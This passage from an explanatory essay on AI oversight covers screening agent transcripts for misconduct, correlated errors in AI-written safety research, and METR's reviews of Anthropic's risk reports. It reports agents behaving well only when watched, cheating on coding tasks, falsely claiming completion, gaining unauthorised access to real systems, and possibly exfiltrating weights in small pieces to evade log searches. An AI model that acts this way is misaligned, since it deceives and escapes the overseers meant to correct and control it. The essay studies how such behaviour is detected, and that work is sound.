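The total depends heavily on the length of the transcripts. At two hours each, it rises to about 840 hours, mostly for reading. Transcripts as long as the ones METR examined would make the plan unworkable, and the staff would have to read selected passages or rely more on AI. The total excludes the time needed to review an AI checker's flags and the years the two people may have spent learning how agents misbehave.

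An overseer with only 150 hours has to choose what to give up. If it keeps all five abilities, the tasks other than reading and settling disputes take 90 hours. That leaves 60 hours, enough for about 85 transcripts at an average of 42 minutes each, including time spent on disputes. If all 85 labels turned out to be right, the staff could rule out an error rate above about 3.5%, compared with 1% for 300 transcripts. They could reach 1% by spending all 150 hours reading, but that figure would cover only errors under a definition that none of them had tested.

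## From checked pieces to a decision to rely on the whole

An overseer can check every piece of a job and still be wrong about the whole. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts are genuine, the screeners labelled each one correctly, and only five contain misconduct. The developer concludes that the model rarely misbehaves, and releases it. That conclusion is false if the agents behaved well only because they could tell somebody was watching. A separate study in which the model answered test questions honestly would not help much if the model could also tell those were tests.

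Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen to a whole programme of alignment research, even if no AI agent tries to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which people first confirm that one agent isn't scheming. That agent and human researchers then assess the safety of its successor, which the developer releases if the assessment is good enough. Each released agent helps assess the next, and people do less of the work each time.

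Each round ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, given all the evidence. It could be a structured safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. To justify a release, it has to show low risk and be calibrated, so that among many agents given a 1% risk of scheming, about one in 100 is scheming.

Errors add up over the generations. If each round had an independent 2% chance of clearing a scheming agent, ten rounds would have an 18% chance of clearing at least one. That agent would then help assess its successors.

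Nobody can safely put a powerful agent where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues identify two especially difficult steps in using the results: judging how much they reveal about the agent itself, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate. They say human judgement is systematically flawed at both steps, so agents that learn from human feedback will pick up the same flaws.

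### Why AI-written errors may be harder to see

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, like the revealing file name in the paper's scheming example, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Eventually, an argument for the safety of a superintelligent system may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

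The amount of research adds to the problem, because agents can write far more studies than people can, so reviewers have to hurry and can miss more hidden connections between studies. A flaw can also spread once agents design the measures as well as trying to score well on them. People chose the scores that Anthropic's automated researchers worked to raise. If an agent had invented a faulty score, every later study that used it would have had the same fault.

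### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

Suppose each of the ten studies has a 20% chance of misleading, meaning that it would give a reassuring result even for a scheming agent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

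Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they all mislead if it is. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, almost 500,000 times higher than if they misled independently. Each study's chance of misleading can still be 20%, with 5 percentage points from the shared assumption and 15 from everything else. Someone who reviewed the studies one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

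Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is scheming, and that studies of a harmless agent always give reassuring results. After ten reassuring studies that share an assumption, the probability of scheming is (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 0.55%.

| Reassuring evidence | Chance that all of it misleads | Remaining probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
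| Ten independent studies | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 88 million |
| Two studies that share the assumption | 7.4% | 0.81% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 5% | 0.55% |
| The same ten, plus one that doesn't need the assumption | 1% | 0.11% |

The last eight studies of the same kind reduce the risk by only about a third, but adding one study of a different kind, no more reliable than the others, then reduces it by four-fifths. An overseer with time for one more check should therefore look for one that would still work if the shared assumption were false, or test the assumption directly.

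If the overseer knows nothing about how the errors in ten studies are related, the chance that all ten mislead could be as high as 20%, the same as for a single study. Clustered errors in a sample cause the same problem, except that here nobody has a list of the clusters.

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents' common weights and training data, to the biases of human reviewers, and to common methods and assumptions. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others don't show up even when someone compares every pair of studies. As an artificial example, suppose three studies each mislead half the time, and the number that mislead is always one or three. Any two of them look independent, but all three mislead together 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

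The connections can also change suddenly. A new agent might learn to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Every study that depended on this being impossible would fail at the same time.

### What is evidence and what is reasoning

The arithmetic of shared errors is certain, but nobody has measured how strongly errors in AI-written safety studies are correlated. The 5% above is invented, and an overseer in practice would have to guess the real figure.

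There is good evidence that models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors go unnoticed. The experiments in which training models on human approval made people accept more wrong answers are more relevant, but they used reading questions and programming problems, not safety work.

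The rest of the case is reasoning from how developers train models and how research works. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research *could* contain more errors than human research. The claim about arguments beyond human understanding applies to systems that don't yet exist. Dismissing these concerns for lack of data would still be unwise, because errors that reviewers miss don't appear in ordinary records of research quality.

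To measure such errors, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the agent's training data ends. Researchers could give the agent the notes and code from the middle of such a project, have it try to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the original team's. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing predictions about groups of related events. An agent might give sensible odds that each of five experiments will fail, yet badly underestimate the chance that all five will.

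Tests like these can correct an agent's habits, such as overstating results or treating related studies as separate evidence, but they can't establish that a new agent will behave like the old ones. Developers also can't wait for a track record of whole assessments, because it would take 299 releases without a scheming agent to support a claim of less than 1% risk with 95% confidence, as with the 299 clean transcripts.

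### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

Carlsmith had already proposed ways around several of these problems. The agents only need to match the best human researchers, not do work far beyond human understanding. They could start with research that people can test, such as experiments on debate, on detecting scheming and on how models behave outside their training. The results would help people decide how far to trust the agents with conceptual work.

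He also suggests a way to get evidence about tasks that people can't judge. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that an agent trained on levels 1 and 2 will do well on level 3.

This is a reasonable approach for agents that aren't scheming. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm the last step without some way of judging level 3. They would also question how reassuring the good record of other sciences is. Physics recovered from its mistakes because later experiments exposed them, but Carlsmith accepts that a mistaken safety assessment may lead to a release before anyone finds the error.

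The disagreement depends partly on whether dangerous flaws will first cause smaller, recoverable failures. Flaws in current models have caused such failures, and developers have learned a lot from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. A more capable model that hid its aims might not produce these early warnings.

### Replacing a thousand studies with a few

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several remedies, most of them still research proposals. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. A network would show the 5% in the example as a single item feeding into ten studies, although somebody would still have to notice the assumption. Debate could help with separate questions, but current versions lack a good way to recombine related, uncertain answers.

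Their most unusual proposal is "compactification". An agent periodically writes a few completely new studies designed to convey what a thousand papers established, so that people don't have to combine the papers themselves. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The better its predictions, the higher the score, which developers could train agents to raise.

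Reviewers could read ten studies far more carefully than a thousand, and would have fewer connections to work out. Using new studies also seems safer than having an agent pick the ten most important existing papers, which would require the overseer to trust the agent's choice. But the score rewards the new studies for reproducing the old conclusions, whether or not they're true. If all thousand papers share a false assumption, the best possible set of ten will probably share it too, so the overseer would still need some evidence from outside the collection.

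Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would at least show which kinds of error get past a particular review process.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers already have to combine evidence this way. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

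Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. To support this second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Other claims concern whether safeguards would prevent harm and whether the company has considered the right threats.

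One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the behavioural tests would be less reassuring, and the evidence against hidden capabilities might be too. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The August report also includes a review by Claude, but this is a weak check on assumptions that Claude may share with the models being assessed.

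METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

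They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their verdict should reassure anyone relying on it. Suppose a review would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the risk was high should still put it at about 16% after the review concludes "low".

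Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The internal report was the only material they used, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither.

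METR has previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

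That kind of reassurance disappears as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much more access for the November review, but outsiders can check little of what it saw. Its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

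In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, but an overseer who relies on an outside verdict should at least know which parts nobody else can check.

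### A procedure for deciding

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by writing down, before seeing the results, what the decision depends on. The following procedure is an inference from the cases above, not an established standard.

1. List every claim that must be true for the decision to be right, in terms precise enough that some result could show it to be false.
2. Record the check behind each claim and what that check left out.
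3. For each check, ask what would have to be false for a good result to mislead. Mark any answer that comes up more than once as a shared assumption.
4. Choose the results that would lead to wider checking or to rejection.
5. Carry out the checks, then accept the work, accept it for a narrower purpose, check more or refuse it.

For the transcripts, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Check | What remains unchecked | Result that changes the plan |
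|---|---|---|---|
| The archive contains every run | Compare it with the launch system's count and the computing bill | Runs missing from all three | Any unexplained gap: find the missing runs first |
| The transcripts show what the agents did | Compare a random 50 with logs the agents couldn't edit | Actions that neither record captures | One falsified passage: compare all 10,000 by program |
| Under 1% of the "clean" labels are wrong | Read 299 at random | The other transcripts, and faults the readers miss | One error: reject the screening |
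| No agent copied its weights to an outside server | Search every log for large transfers | Transfers in many small pieces | One case: investigate and rescreen everything |
| The definition covers the misconduct that matters | Have an outside expert write another definition independently, then compare | Kinds that neither definition includes | A serious omission: rescreen for it |

Writing the list can change the plan before anyone reads a transcript. If the staff notice only 80% of planted misconduct, the overseer has to either plan for 373 readings instead of 299 or make a weaker claim.

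The list also shows where checks share assumptions. The third and fourth checks both rely on the transcripts, so both could fail if the agents falsified them. Staff and screeners also use the same definition of misconduct. If the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that this definition omits something serious, rereading transcripts under it can't bring the risk below 5%.

All five claims must hold. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, even if the errors are correlated. If the overseer estimates these chances at 1%, 2%, 3%, 1% and 5%, the total risk is at most 12%. The estimates are partly guesswork, but they suggest that any spare time should go to the definition.

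Claims about things that everyone assumes are working are easy to forget. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program meant to detect dangerous requests. Writing down the claim "the classifier is running", with a test beside it, might have exposed the gap sooner.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how one result can justify much wider checking. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a group of transcripts that the search had missed.

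The missing group disproved the claim that Anthropic had looked everywhere it needed to. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful test of the new search, but four successes out of four are consistent with a catch rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests by one outside partner, whose set-up had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet. The search may be worse at finding incidents with a different cause, particularly any that Claude would not recognise as misconduct.

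After the checks, the overseer should record which claims it accepts, why, and when the acceptance expires. METR's main reason for considering Anthropic's July models low-risk no longer applies once a much more capable model replaces them. Likewise, a good screening of these 10,000 transcripts doesn't clear the next version of the agents. If the staff run out of time to search for transfers of model weights, the developer might still use the labels to estimate how common ordinary misconduct is, but it shouldn't cite them as evidence that no agent copied itself.
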